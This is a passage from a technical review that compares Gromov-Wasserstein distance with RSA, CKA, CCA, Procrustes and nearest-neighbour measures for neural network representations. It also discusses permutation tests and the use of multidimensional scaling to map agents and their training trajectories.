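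In *Statistical analysis of random objects via metric measure Laplacians*, Mordant and Munk (2022) develop inference for another summary, the spectrum of an operator built from the distances and weights. All such summaries avoid the search over couplings but may miss some differences.

Tests on the GW distance itself came later. *Limit Laws for Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment with Applications to Testing Graph Isomorphisms* (Rioux, Goldfeld and Kato, 2024) derived the first limiting distributions for GW values estimated from samples. The 2026 duality paper by Rioux and colleagues, whose isomorphism test the previous section described, extends these results to any two finite metric measure spaces, including non-isomorphic ones.

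The non-isomorphic case matters most for a claim of similarity. An analyst could decide in advance how small a GW distance counts as "nearly the same", then check whether a confidence interval lies entirely below that threshold. The limit theorem is a step towards such intervals, but it doesn't yet provide a practical way to compute them. When several couplings are optimal, the limiting distribution is generally not normal, and it depends on features of the populations that are hard to estimate. Resampling with smaller samples is possible in principle, but Rioux and colleagues note that it is sensitive to the sample size chosen and requires solving many GW problems.

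### Comparing many agents

Twenty agents form 190 pairs. If we test every pair at the 5% level, we expect about ten false positives even when no two agents share any structure. Dividing the level by 190 corrects for this, but a p-value that small requires at least 3,799 shuffles per pair, each with its own multi-start search. We can use less computation by shuffling all agents at once, recording the lowest GW value among the 190 pairs, and repeating. An unshuffled pair then counts as significant only if its value is lower than 95% of these minima.

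The 190 values are also not independent. One unusual agent affects 19 of them, so treating them as separate observations overstates the evidence.

Often the question is about groups, for example whether networks trained on photos have a different structure from networks trained on drawings. The test statistic is then the average GW value between groups minus the average within groups, and the test recomputes it after randomly reassigning agents to groups. One has to compute the GW value for each pair of agents only once, because reassignment changes only the group labels. With few agents, the p-value cannot be very small. Six agents can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Eight agents can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03.

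*Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov--Wasserstein Learning* proves that such a permutation test controls its false-positive rate for any statistic, as long as the agents are exchangeable between groups under the null hypothesis. In the paper's simulations, a noisy cloud of points from either a circle or a stretched circle stood in for each agent. When the stretch was small, the test with 8 clouds per group detected the difference in 2.5% of trials, which is no better than chance. With 96 per group, it detected the difference in 97.5%. When the stretch was twice as large, 32 clouds per group were enough to detect it in every trial.

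## How it compares with the similarity measures used on neural networks

Researchers who compare neural networks usually give both networks the same inputs, so they know which item in one corresponds to which in the other. The standard similarity measures depend on this correspondence but GW distance does not use it, which explains most of the differences between them.

### The common measures

In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are the two agents' representation matrices for the same $n$ items in the same order, after subtracting each unit's mean activation. $D$ and $D'$ are the dissimilarity matrices.

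Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two agents' distances over all pairs of items:

$$r=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(D_{ij},\,D'_{ij}\right).$$

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes Spearman's rank correlation as the traditional choice for RSA. It uses only the order of the distances. Pearson's correlation is also common. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses it to compare networks with people. All RSA values below are Pearson correlations.

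Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead of distances. Let $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$ be the tables of inner products between items. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\langle K,L\rangle$ adds up the products of corresponding entries and $\|K\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between two tables, each read as one long vector. It lies between 0 and 1. Statisticians know it as the RV coefficient, as *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) also describes a nonlinear version, which replaces each inner product with $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2h^2)$. With a small width $h$, only items that are close together have much influence.

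Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch left after the best rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The formula gives the exact minimum, so there is no risk of a poor local one.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first agent's units and a weighted sum of the second agent's units that correlate as strongly as possible across items. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The resulting correlations are the singular values of

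$$(X^{\top}X)^{-1/2}\,X^{\top}Y\,(Y^{\top}Y)^{-1/2},$$

and their mean is a common similarity score. A variant called SVCCA first discards the directions in which each agent's representations vary least.

Mutual nearest neighbours is the average share of neighbours that an item has in common in the two agents. If $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$ are the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in each agent, the score is

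$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}.$$

The value of $k$ determines how local the comparison is. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models and uses $k=5$ as a check on CKA.

The table assumes Euclidean distances. A measure counts as a true metric here if it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only for agents it treats as equivalent.

| Measure | Needs the known correspondence | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map | True metric | Steps for $n$ items and $d$ units |
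|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | yes | yes | yes | no | after taking the arccosine | $n^2d$ |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | after taking the arccosine | $nd^2$ or $n^2d$ |
| Procrustes | yes | yes | only if normalised | no | yes | $nd^2+d^3$ |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | after taking the arccosine | $nd^2+d^3$ |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | yes | yes | yes | no | one minus the score is, between patterns of neighbours | $n^2d$ |
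| GW | no | yes | only if normalised | no | yes | about $n^3$ per round, with many rounds and starts |

Only GW comes without a guarantee that the program has found the right value.

### Fixing the coupling turns GW into a relative of RSA

Suppose we don't search for a coupling but impose the known correspondence, with $\Gamma_{ii}=1/n$ and every other entry zero. The GW sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{ij}\right)^2,$$

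the mean squared difference between the two dissimilarity matrices. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, make the same connection between GW and an existing measure based on the difference of the two matrices.

To see how this relates to RSA, let $\bar d$ and $\tau$ be the mean and standard deviation of the first agent's distances between different items, and $\bar d'$ and $\tau'$ those of the second agent's. Expanding the square gives

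$$\frac{n-1}{n}\left[(\bar d-\bar d')^2+(\tau-\tau')^2+2\,\tau\tau'(1-r)\right],$$

where $r$ is the RSA correlation. RSA keeps only $r$, while the GW sum also registers whether one agent's distances are larger or more varied than the other's.

Relabelling the second agent's items changes $r$ but not the means or standard deviations. When both agents have $n$ equally weighted items and Euclidean distances, some one-to-one matching is always optimal for GW. The squared GW distance is then the same expression with $r$ replaced by $r_{\max}$, the highest RSA correlation any relabelling can produce. For the trapezium and the kite from earlier, which have identical lists of distances, $r_{\max}$ is only 0.47.

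The expression also explains why the unrelated agents of the previous section have a tiny GW distance. Their distances hardly vary, so $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are small, and the last term is tiny even when $r$ is zero. RSA would show the lack of agreement.

CKA and Procrustes distance each have a counterpart that searches for the correspondence. CKA's counterpart is inner-product GW. If we scale $K$ and $L$ so that $\|K\|_F=\|L\|_F=1$, the inner-product GW sum at the known correspondence is $(2-2\,\mathrm{CKA})/n^2$. The counterpart of Procrustes distance is Procrustes–Wasserstein distance, and the two are equal at the known correspondence, apart from a factor that depends on $n$.

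### The triangle with its labels permuted

Agent A places items a, b and c at the corners of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Agent E uses the same corners as agent B but assigns the items differently, with a at (6, 0), b at (10, 0) and c at (10, 3). The distances ab, ac and bc are 3, 4 and 5 in A and 4, 5 and 3 in E.

Both lists have mean 4, so the deviations are −1, 0 and 1 in A, and 0, 1 and −1 in E. The products of matching deviations add up to −1, and each list's squared deviations add up to 2, so the RSA correlation is −1/2.

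For CKA we need the centred inner products. In units of 1/9, they are:

| | aa | bb | cc | ab | ac | bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 52 | 73 | −2 | −23 | −50 |
| E | 73 | 25 | 52 | −23 | −50 | −2 |

The products add up to 9,513, counting the last three columns twice because each table is symmetric. Each agent's squared entries add up to 14,724. CKA is therefore 9,513/14,724, or about 0.65.

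The other measures follow from the same coordinates:

| Measure | A compared with E | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | −0.5 | Are the pairs that lie far apart in A also far apart in E? |
| Linear CKA | 0.65 | How closely do the items' centred inner products agree? |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 4.1 | How far are items from their counterparts after the best rotation? |
| Mean CCA | 1 | Can linear maps bring the two agents into agreement? |
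| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | 1/3 | Do items keep their nearest neighbour? |
| GW sum at the known correspondence | 4/3 | How much do the labelled distances differ? |
| Squared GW distance | 0 | Do the agents have the same shape under some matching? |

The RSA and GW results are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other. A and E differ in which items are similar, but their points form the same triangle.

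The CKA value is below 0.76, the average over all six ways of assigning the three items to E's corners, so it does not indicate moderate agreement. The entries aa, bb and cc push CKA up whatever the labels are, because they are squared lengths and therefore always positive.

The perfect CCA score is just as uninformative. Three centred points span at most two dimensions, and each agent's points span both, so a linear map can turn any such triangle into any other. More generally, Klabunde and colleagues report that when a layer has more units than there are items, a measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear map treats all full-rank representations as the same.

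### What one measure implies about another

Williams and colleagues point out that the usual RSA, CKA and CCA scores do not give distances that obey the triangle inequality. A clustering program may therefore wrongly group two agents because both resemble a third. For example, suppose three agents represent a large animal, a small animal, a large vehicle and a small vehicle. The first encodes only category, the second only size, and the third both equally strongly. The third agent has a CKA of 0.71 with each of the others, which have a CKA of 0 with each other. If distance is one minus CKA, the first two agents are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of their distances to the third (0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58).

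Taking the arccosine fixes this. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and so is a Pearson correlation, where the angle is between two lists after subtracting each list's mean. The arccosine recovers that angle, and angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality. With CKA, the two steps in the example are 45 degrees each and the direct angle is 90 degrees. Williams and colleagues apply the same fix to the mean canonical correlation.

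High CKA also limits the Procrustes distance. If we scale both agents so that $\|K\|_F=\|L\|_F=1$, a standard matrix inequality (due to Powers and Størmer) gives

$$\min_Q\|X-YQ\|_F^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\ell}\,\sqrt{2-2\,\mathrm{CKA}},$$

where $\ell$ is the rank of $K-L$, at most $n-1$. A CKA of exactly 1 therefore means a Procrustes distance of 0. Just below 1, the guarantee weakens quickly. With 1,000 items and a CKA of 0.99, the right-hand side can be as large as 4.5. If a single direction carries nearly all the variance, each agent's total squared size is only about 1, and the Procrustes distance could never have been that large anyway. So CKA can be close to 1 while the agents differ in many directions of small variance. This fits the experiment by Ding and colleagues in the previous section, where CKA tolerated the removal of more principal components than Procrustes distance did.

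Some of the measures also have an interpretation in terms of what a linear readout could extract from a layer. Let $z$ be a list of target values, for example 1 for each animal and −1 for each vehicle. Ridge regression, which fits a linear readout with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, predicts

$$\hat z=K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}z.$$

To compare two agents, we can fit such a readout to each, multiply their predictions item by item and add up the products. We then average this sum over random targets and divide it by the geometric mean of the same average for each agent with itself. The result depends only on $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the predictions are nearly proportional to $Kz$ and $Lz$, and the result is CKA. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the predictions become projections of $z$, and the result is the mean squared canonical correlation if both layers have the same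 number of independent directions. CKA therefore measures how well heavily penalised readouts agree on average, and CCA measures this for unpenalised readouts, but neither guarantees agreement on a particular target.

A low GW distance does not guarantee, even on average, that the same linear readouts work for both agents. Suppose one agent places cat, dog, car and truck at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places cat, car, dog and truck at those positions. Their GW distance is 0, a perfect match, but their CKA similarity is 0.04. A single threshold separates animals from vehicles in the first agent but not in the second.

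### How reliable the scores are

An early test was whether a measure could identify corresponding layers in copies of a network trained from different random starts. Layer 3 of one copy should resemble layer 3 of another more than it resembles layer 6. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, CKA passed this test, while CCA and its variants failed. However, a measure can pass by separating layers without capturing differences that matter for behaviour.

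CKA overstates similarity, and the bias is larger when there are fewer items. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, computed it between sets of independent random vectors, with 10,000 items in 1,024 dimensions, and got 0.093 instead of 0. For random data like these, with $n$ items in $d$ dimensions, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With only 100 items in 1,000 dimensions, as in the random-vector example of the previous section, it is about 0.91, so unrelated agents would seem to agree almost perfectly.

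An unbiased version of CKA corrects for this. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) uses it to compare language models with brain scans, where items are few and measurements many. Procrustes distance and CCA have the same weakness when items are scarce. In 1,000 dimensions, a rotation can nearly align two sets of 100 random points, and their mean canonical correlation is exactly 1. For the same points, RSA stays near 0, and mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$ gives about 0.10, the chance level.

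Adding items helps, but sometimes slowly. Williams and colleagues compared convolutional layers, which process images, using a rotation-invariant distance on the flattened activations. The distance was still rising at 10,000 images. A version that accounts for the spatial layout of the images levelled off sooner.

A few dominant dimensions can also make agents look more similar than they are on most of these measures. The two agents in the earlier example agree only on which of 100 items are animals and which are vehicles. If the items within each category are placed at random, RSA and CKA are both above 0.99, and the GW distance is near zero. Only mutual nearest neighbours shows how little the agents share. With $k=10$ it is about 0.20, because the ten items closest to any given item are a random draw from the same category.

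Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, raise a different objection. If one network represents its inputs on a flat sheet and another on the same sheet rolled up, distances along the sheet are the same in both, but Procrustes distance and CKA show a large difference because they compare positions in the surrounding space. The common measures also made the opposite error, giving high similarity between networks from "rich" training, which changes the hidden features substantially, and "lazy" training, which barely changes them, although the two are known to lead to different computations.

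GW also has the rolled-sheet problem when it uses straight-line distances. Because it accepts any table of distances, it can avoid the problem by using distances measured along the sheet. RSA could use the same table, so this advantage comes from the choice of distance, not from the search for a coupling.

### Direct comparisons of GW with other measures

Gahtan and colleagues compared GW with CKA in a small pilot on the layers of three language models. For each model, they took 256 text passages, computed the Euclidean distances between the passages' representations at each layer, and divided these distances by their mean. They then used a conditional-gradient solver to calculate the GW value for every pair of layers and correlated these values with the CKA values for the same pairs.

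| Rank correlation between | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW and CKA | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| GW and the number of layers apart | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| CKA and the number of layers apart | −0.48 | −0.89 | −0.82 |

The negative sign in the first row is expected because GW measures difference and CKA measures similarity. The two measures agree on the broad pattern, but in OLMo-2 they often rank pairs of layers differently. The pilot doesn't show why. Possible reasons are that GW ignores which passage is which, that it uses distances instead of inner products, and that its solver may stop at a local minimum. Evaluating the GW sum at the known correspondence matches each passage to itself without a search, so any remaining disagreement with CKA would come from using distances instead of inner products.

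Gahtan and colleagues kept CKA for their main analysis because they could calculate a reference value for it. In these models, each layer adds an update to a running total. If the updates all have the same covariance and are uncorrelated with each other, the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, is $i/j$. Layers 10 and 20 would have a CKA of 0.5 even though every layer added something new. Gahtan and colleagues know of no such formula for GW.

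Gao and colleagues compared GW with a wider range of measures, including RSA, CKA, CCA and Wasserstein distance. They computed each measure between layers to find groups of consecutive layers that work together, which they call sub-networks.

The researchers first tested GW distance on a small three-block transformer that had to calculate three nested sums, each reduced to its remainder after division by a fixed number. They trained one block at a time, so they knew where the network computed the first two results. Among 93 internal representations, the output of the first block had the lowest GW distance to the first result (0.02), and the output of the second block had the lowest distance to the second result (0.03). For the final result, nine representations were about equally close (0.04), including the outputs of both the second and the third block, so GW distance did not pinpoint where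 the network computed it.

The other tasks had no known answer. In a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, the GW distances split the 12 blocks into two groups, 1–8 and 9–12. CKA showed similar groups with more variation inside them, and the groups were harder to see with RSA, CCA and Wasserstein distance. On a second dataset, of film reviews, RSA and CKA also showed groups, but with a different boundary. In an image classifier, RSA and CKA changed gradually from layer to layer, while GW showed three or four distinct groups.

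Gao and colleagues treat clearer groups as a sign that GW works better, but a measure could also draw sharp boundaries where the network changes gradually. To check, they froze the early blocks of BERT and fine-tuned only the later ones:

| Blocks fine-tuned | Accuracy on Yelp |
|---|---|
| all | 97.87% |
| 8–12 | 97.47% |
| 9–12 | 97.43% |
| 10–12 | 97.19% |
| 11–12 | 96.70% |
| 12 only | 93.11% |

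Freezing block 9 reduces performance more than freezing block 8, as expected from the GW boundary. But the drop keeps growing with each further block and is by far the largest at block 11. These numbers fit a gradual increase in importance at least as well as a boundary at block 9.

For a batch of 16 reviews and five random pairs of layers, the GW solver returned one-to-one matchings that did not pair each review with itself. Gao and colleagues think measures with a fixed matching would handle this case badly. But both layers in each pair belong to the same network and process the same reviews, so the correct matching pairs each review with itself. The low GW values show that the layers have similar shapes, not that they treat individual reviews alike.

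The study's data on neighbours also give little sign that the layers preserve local neighbourhoods. For three of the 16 reviews, the researchers used a two-dimensional projection to list the five nearest neighbours in each block. The overlap with the initial block, calculated as shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours, averaged 0.26 to 0.27, compared with about 0.21 by chance. This evidence is weak because the projection distorts distances.

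In Parra's comparison of a language model with brain scans, removing the model's information about word order both raised the GW distance to the brain data and flattened the curve of CKA across layers.

### Matching neurons instead of items

A coupling can also match the units of two networks. If both networks have processed the same $n$ items, each unit has a list of $n$ responses, so the units of both networks are points in the same $n$-dimensional space. Matching them is therefore an ordinary Wasserstein problem, which a program can solve exactly.

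Williams and colleagues describe the one-to-one version for layers of equal size. It minimises $\|X-YP\|_F$ over all reorderings $P$ of the units and takes about $nd^2+d^3$ steps. The soft matching distance extends this to layers of different sizes by allowing a unit to split its weight. If $x_u$ and $y_v$ are the response lists of units $u$ and $v$, its square is

$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}\|x_u-y_v\|^2\,T_{uv},$$

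where $T$ is a coupling of the units, with equal weight on every unit of a layer.

This measure is stricter than the others because it is sensitive to rotation. In the example with four photos, the original network's two units respond to cat, dog, car and truck with (1, 2, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 1, 2). Swapping the units leaves both lists intact, so the matching distance is 0. In the rotated version, the lists are (−3.4, −2.8, 2.2, 1.4) and (3.8, 4.6, 4.6, 5.2), and the best one-to-one matching of units has a total squared difference of 88. RSA, CKA, Procrustes distance and GW all treat the rotated version as identical to the original.

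This strictness is useful only if individual units mean something. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions the looser comparisons already imply the stricter one. Suppose that linear maps (with shifts) carry one network's representations exactly onto the other's in two adjacent layers, and that the task uses every unit's nonlinearity in the earlier layer. Then each unit in that layer must match a single unit in the other network, up to scaling. This is because a ReLU unit's output bends where its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map cannot remove or move this bend, so both networks must bend in the same places.

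If the task forces a layer to use at least $m$ of its $d$ units in this way, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units must match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. They also prove versions for approximate agreement, with correspondingly weaker guarantees. But the conclusion applies to networks with few or no surplus units. The constructions by Theiss and colleagues in the first section, which reshape a network's relational structure without changing its output, rely on surplus units.

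Computing the soft matching distance requires knowing which items correspond across agents, just as computing GW requires knowing which units belong to the same agent. Augmented GW, one of the measures Gao and colleagues tested, finds a matching of items and a matching of units at the same time.

### Whether to use a correspondence that one has

When the experimenter knows which items correspond, ignoring that information seems wasteful. Using it makes the calculation exact and fast, and allows a simple test in which the analyst shuffles the labels. Most questions people ask about networks also involve this correspondence. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models by their responses to the same prompts, using both distances that keep the prompts paired and GW. If one model's answers to medical questions were arranged like another's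 answers to cooking questions, the GW distance between the models could be small, even though the difference would matter to someone choosing between them.

However, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* that RSA's strict pairing makes it less flexible than GW when the correspondence is only approximate. A caption, for instance, describes part of a photo, and many captions would suit several photos. They wanted to predict which image network would work best when combined with a given language model. Using 1,000 captioned images, they compared each image network's representations of the photos with the language model's representations of the captions. They then trained the combined models and averaged each one's scores on nine benchmarks.

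| Measure | Correlation with final performance (absolute value, 14 image networks) |
|---|---|
| GW | 0.66 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.61 (in the wrong direction) |
| RSA | 0.48 |
| CCA | 0.04 |

They also used each measure to pick an image network in six settings, which varied the language model, the training data and the size of the candidates. With GW they picked the best candidate every time, and with RSA they never did.

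This is the best evidence so far that leaving out a known pairing can improve a prediction, but it has limits. With 14 networks, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.88, which easily includes RSA's 0.48. The six settings are also not independent, because the image networks ranked much the same for both language models. GW differs from RSA both in searching for a matching and in being affected by how varied each agent's distances are. The GW sum at the true pairing would show whether the search itself helps, but Li and colleagues' table of correlations does not include it.

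A stronger argument is that one can withhold the correspondence during the search, then use it to calculate the matching rate. This is a harder test than RSA. The two agents that agree only on animals versus vehicles have an RSA correlation above 0.99, but the search matches only about 2 of their 100 items correctly. Unlike a high correlation, a high matching rate shows that the distances alone are enough to identify individual items.

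The harder test can also fail for reasons unrelated to how well the networks agree. In the four-photo example, the original and rotated networks have an RSA correlation of exactly 1, but because of the symmetry described earlier, a program can find a perfect fit and still match every item wrongly.

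## Drawing representations and their trajectories with multidimensional scaling

Comparing twenty agents in pairs gives 190 GW values, and one agent's training run can give thousands of distances between its successive states. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a table of these distances into a map, placing one point for each row so that distances between points approximate those in the table. Clusters and paths are much easier to see on the map, but some of them come from the drawing method rather than the agents.

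### Classical MDS on the 3-4-5 triangle

Suppose all we know about agent A is that the distances between its items a, b and c are 3, 4 and 5. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) gives three steps for recovering coordinates from distances like these.

1. Square every distance. For A this gives 9 for ab, 16 for ac and 25 for bc.
2. Double-centre the table. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. For ab this is −½ × (9 − 25/3 − 34/3 + 100/9) = −2/9.
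3. Find the eigenvectors of the new table, which are the lists of numbers that the table only stretches when it multiplies them. The stretching factors are the eigenvalues. Scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the root of its eigenvalue. The result is one axis of the map.

The second step works because a squared distance equals $h_i\cdot h_i+h_j\cdot h_j-2\,h_i\cdot h_j$. The first term is constant along a row and the second along a column, so centring removes both, and multiplying by −½ turns the remaining term into a centred inner product. For A, these are the same centred inner products used to calculate CKA in the previous section.

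The eigenvalues are about 12.96, 3.70 and 0, so two axes are enough:

| Item | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.66 | −1.53 |
| b | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| c | −2.81 | 0.46 |

These points are exactly 3, 4 and 5 apart. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates on its axis, so the first axis alone keeps 12.96/16.67, or 78%, of the total. On that axis, however, the distances become 1.49, 3.47 and 4.96, so the longest barely changes but the shortest is halved. A high overall percentage therefore doesn't guarantee that the distance between any particular pair is preserved.

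If the distances are Euclidean, classical MDS produces the same map as principal component analysis (PCA). Let $X$ be the centred representation matrix. PCA finds directions $w$ with $X^{\top}Xw=\lambda w$ and plots the items at $Xw$. Multiplying both sides by $X$ gives $XX^{\top}(Xw)=\lambda(Xw)$, so $Xw$ is an eigenvector of $XX^{\top}$, the table of inner products from the second step. The two maps can differ only by a reflection or, when eigenvalues are equal, a rotation. Unlike PCA, MDS needs only the table of distances, so it also works on similarity ratings or GW values.

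### Minimising stress

The other main version of MDS looks directly for the points $z_i$ whose distances best fit the table. It minimises the stress,

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(D_{ij}-\|z_i-z_j\|\right)^2.$$

If the triangle has to fit on a line, the lowest possible stress is 4/3. The arrangement that achieves it puts a between b and c, 2.33 from b and 3.33 from c, so b and c are 5.67 apart. Every distance is then wrong by 2/3. The first axis of classical MDS has a higher stress, 2.55, because it is a projection and can only shorten distances.

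Stress has local minima. With b in the middle the lowest possible stress is 16/3, and with c in the middle it is 12. No small move improves either arrangement, because two points would have to pass through each other to change the order. The usual algorithm, SMACOF, replaces the stress with a simpler function that is never below it and equals it at the current arrangement. It moves the points to the minimum of that function and repeats. Stress never rises, but the search can end at a local minimum. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling*, note that this is more likely in few dimensions. This matters because people mostly use multidimensional scaling to draw flat maps.

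*Complex systems* (2016) also describes non-metric MDS, which preserves only the ranking of the distances. It suits ratings whose numbers mean little beyond their order, but distances on the resulting map have no units.

### Three kinds of map

| What a point stands for | Where the distances come from | What a trajectory is |
|---|---|---|
| One item or state of one agent | That agent's own vectors or ratings | The states the agent passes through while it acts |
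| A whole agent, or a snapshot of one | GW or another distance between agents | One agent's snapshots in order of training or version |
| An item or state of either of two agents | Distances within each agent, plus an alignment | One path per agent in a shared frame |

In all three, overlaying separately fitted maps is meaningless unless they are aligned first. Reversing an axis changes no distance, so a program can return either orientation. If it maps agent A twice and flips the first axis the second time, item c moves from −2.81 to 2.81 although the agent has not changed. For the equilateral agent C, both eigenvalues are 8, so every rotation of its map is equally good, and tiny measurement errors determine which one the program returns.

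### States of one agent

Two runs of the same network need no special alignment, because the same units produce both sets of states and we can measure the distance from any state in one run to any state in the other. We can therefore fit one map to all the states together.

*Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) compared runs this way, using PCA on the vectors. The agents moved around a 15 × 15 grid. Moving right made their observations less noisy, and moving up improved a hidden variable for the state of the body, which they sensed only through a limited internal signal. Each agent's network also had a slowly changing internal state, $g$, meant to accumulate its history. Pae presents the work as a study of minimal conditions for having a perspective and does not claim that the agents are conscious.

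After training, Pae froze the weights and ran each agent for 160 steps under two conditions, one normal and one with a shock that lowered the body variable by 0.08 at each of steps 60 to 79. Pae then measured how far apart the paths of $g$ were during steps 80 to 159, after the shock ended.

| Version of the agent (30 trained copies each) | Median displacement of $g$ |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 |
| Without the training term that ties actions to the body's needs | 0.19 |
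| Without the body signal that updates $g$ | 0.04 |

The displacement correlated at 0.76 with a change in how $g$ shaped the processing of identical inputs, so it is more than a visible gap in a plot. But it is not clear that $g$ itself retains a trace of the shock. In Pae's equation, the body variable loses only 0.5% of a disturbance at each step. Unless the agent's movements correct the disturbance, about two-thirds of the shock's effect on the body remains at step 159, and this continuing difference could produce much of the displacement. Running the agents until the body variable has recovered, or resetting it at step 80, would distinguish this explanation from memory in $g$.

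The 30 copies also have different coordinates for $g$, so only the lengths of their displacements can be compared, not their directions.

### Whole agents and snapshots as points

Suppose an agent's three items form triangle C early in training, triangle A later, and triangle A at twice the size by the end. The GW distances are 0.67 for the first step, 3.33 for the second, and 3.53 from start to finish. A map of these snapshots shows a short step followed by one about five times as long, although the shape changed only in the short one. If we first divide each snapshot's distances by their spread, the first step becomes 0.20 and the second becomes 0. A long training trajectory may therefore reflect only growing activations.

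With many agents, the distance table has to include every agent at every time. If an analyst instead makes separate maps of 20 agents in January and June, an arrow from an agent's January position to its June position reflects both the agent's change and an arbitrary rotation between the maps.

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a full table of this kind for 99 simulated members of the US Congress. Every agent used the same language model, Ministral-8B, which received the two tweets most relevant to each question from those its member had posted up to a given date. At each of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, every agent answered each of 100 questions on a topic 25 times. Bridgeford and Helm converted the answers to vectors, averaged the 25 vectors for each question, and took the Euclidean distance between the resulting lists of averages.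 Their table has 99 × 14 = 1,386 rows, and they call the map that classical MDS draws from it a temporal data kernel perspective space.

Unlike GW, these distances keep the questions paired.

To test whether an agent had changed between two dates, they pooled its answers from both, randomly reshuffled them between the dates, and placed the reshuffled agent on the existing axes. A real change should exceed most of the distances that reshuffling produces. In simulations, the test's false-alarm rate was 5–10%, instead of the intended 5%. They then ranked the 13 steps between consecutive dates by average shift and correlated the ranking with how close each step was to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic.

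| Topic of the questions | Kendall rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Candy and chocolate | 0.01 | 0.956 |

The candy questions are a good control, since a general drift in how members write would have affected them too. The contrast with politics is weaker evidence because, with 13 steps, a rank correlation varies by about 0.2 by chance, which is more than the gap between 0.51 and 0.34.

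Bridgeford and Helm drew the published trajectories by projecting a three-dimensional map onto the direction that best separates Republicans from Democrats, so some of the visible gap between the parties is due to the choice of direction. This choice does not affect the tests, which use distances in the original three-dimensional map.

Other maps of language models exist, including one of 32 models that a later section covers. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) mapped 100 models according to what they would do in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They computed the log-probability that each model assigned to each of the 10,388 actions in 500 recorded games. A model's coordinates are its log-probabilities minus that model's average, so a new model can be added to the map without running it in the game.

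Fujikawa and colleagues also ran the games with eight of the models and measured directly how much the models' distributions of action sequences differed. Over the 28 pairs, the map's estimates ranked the differences almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but they were too large, typically by a factor of 7.5. Among the 100 models, neighbours on the map tended to act alike, and this similarity faded by about the 30th neighbour. They conclude that the map shows which models are similar, but not how different dissimilar models are.

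Long distances are even less reliable in their drawing of the 100 models, because they made it with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but largely doesn't preserve the size of the gaps between groups. They rightly identified each model's neighbours from the original coordinates rather than from the drawing.

In a second map, made with PCA, the arrows show changes in design rather than the passage of time. Each arrow runs from a model with a basic harness (the software around the model that manages its history, planning and reasoning) to the same model with one component added. For 12 models on the τ-bench benchmark, the sum of two arrows predicted the effect of adding both components fairly well, with a median cosine of 0.90 between the predicted and actual displacement. The median was only 0.63 on ALFWorld and 0.81 on SWE-Bench. These cosines were calculated in the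 full space. The drawing's two axes have different scales, so the angles on the page don't match the real ones.

### Two agents in one frame

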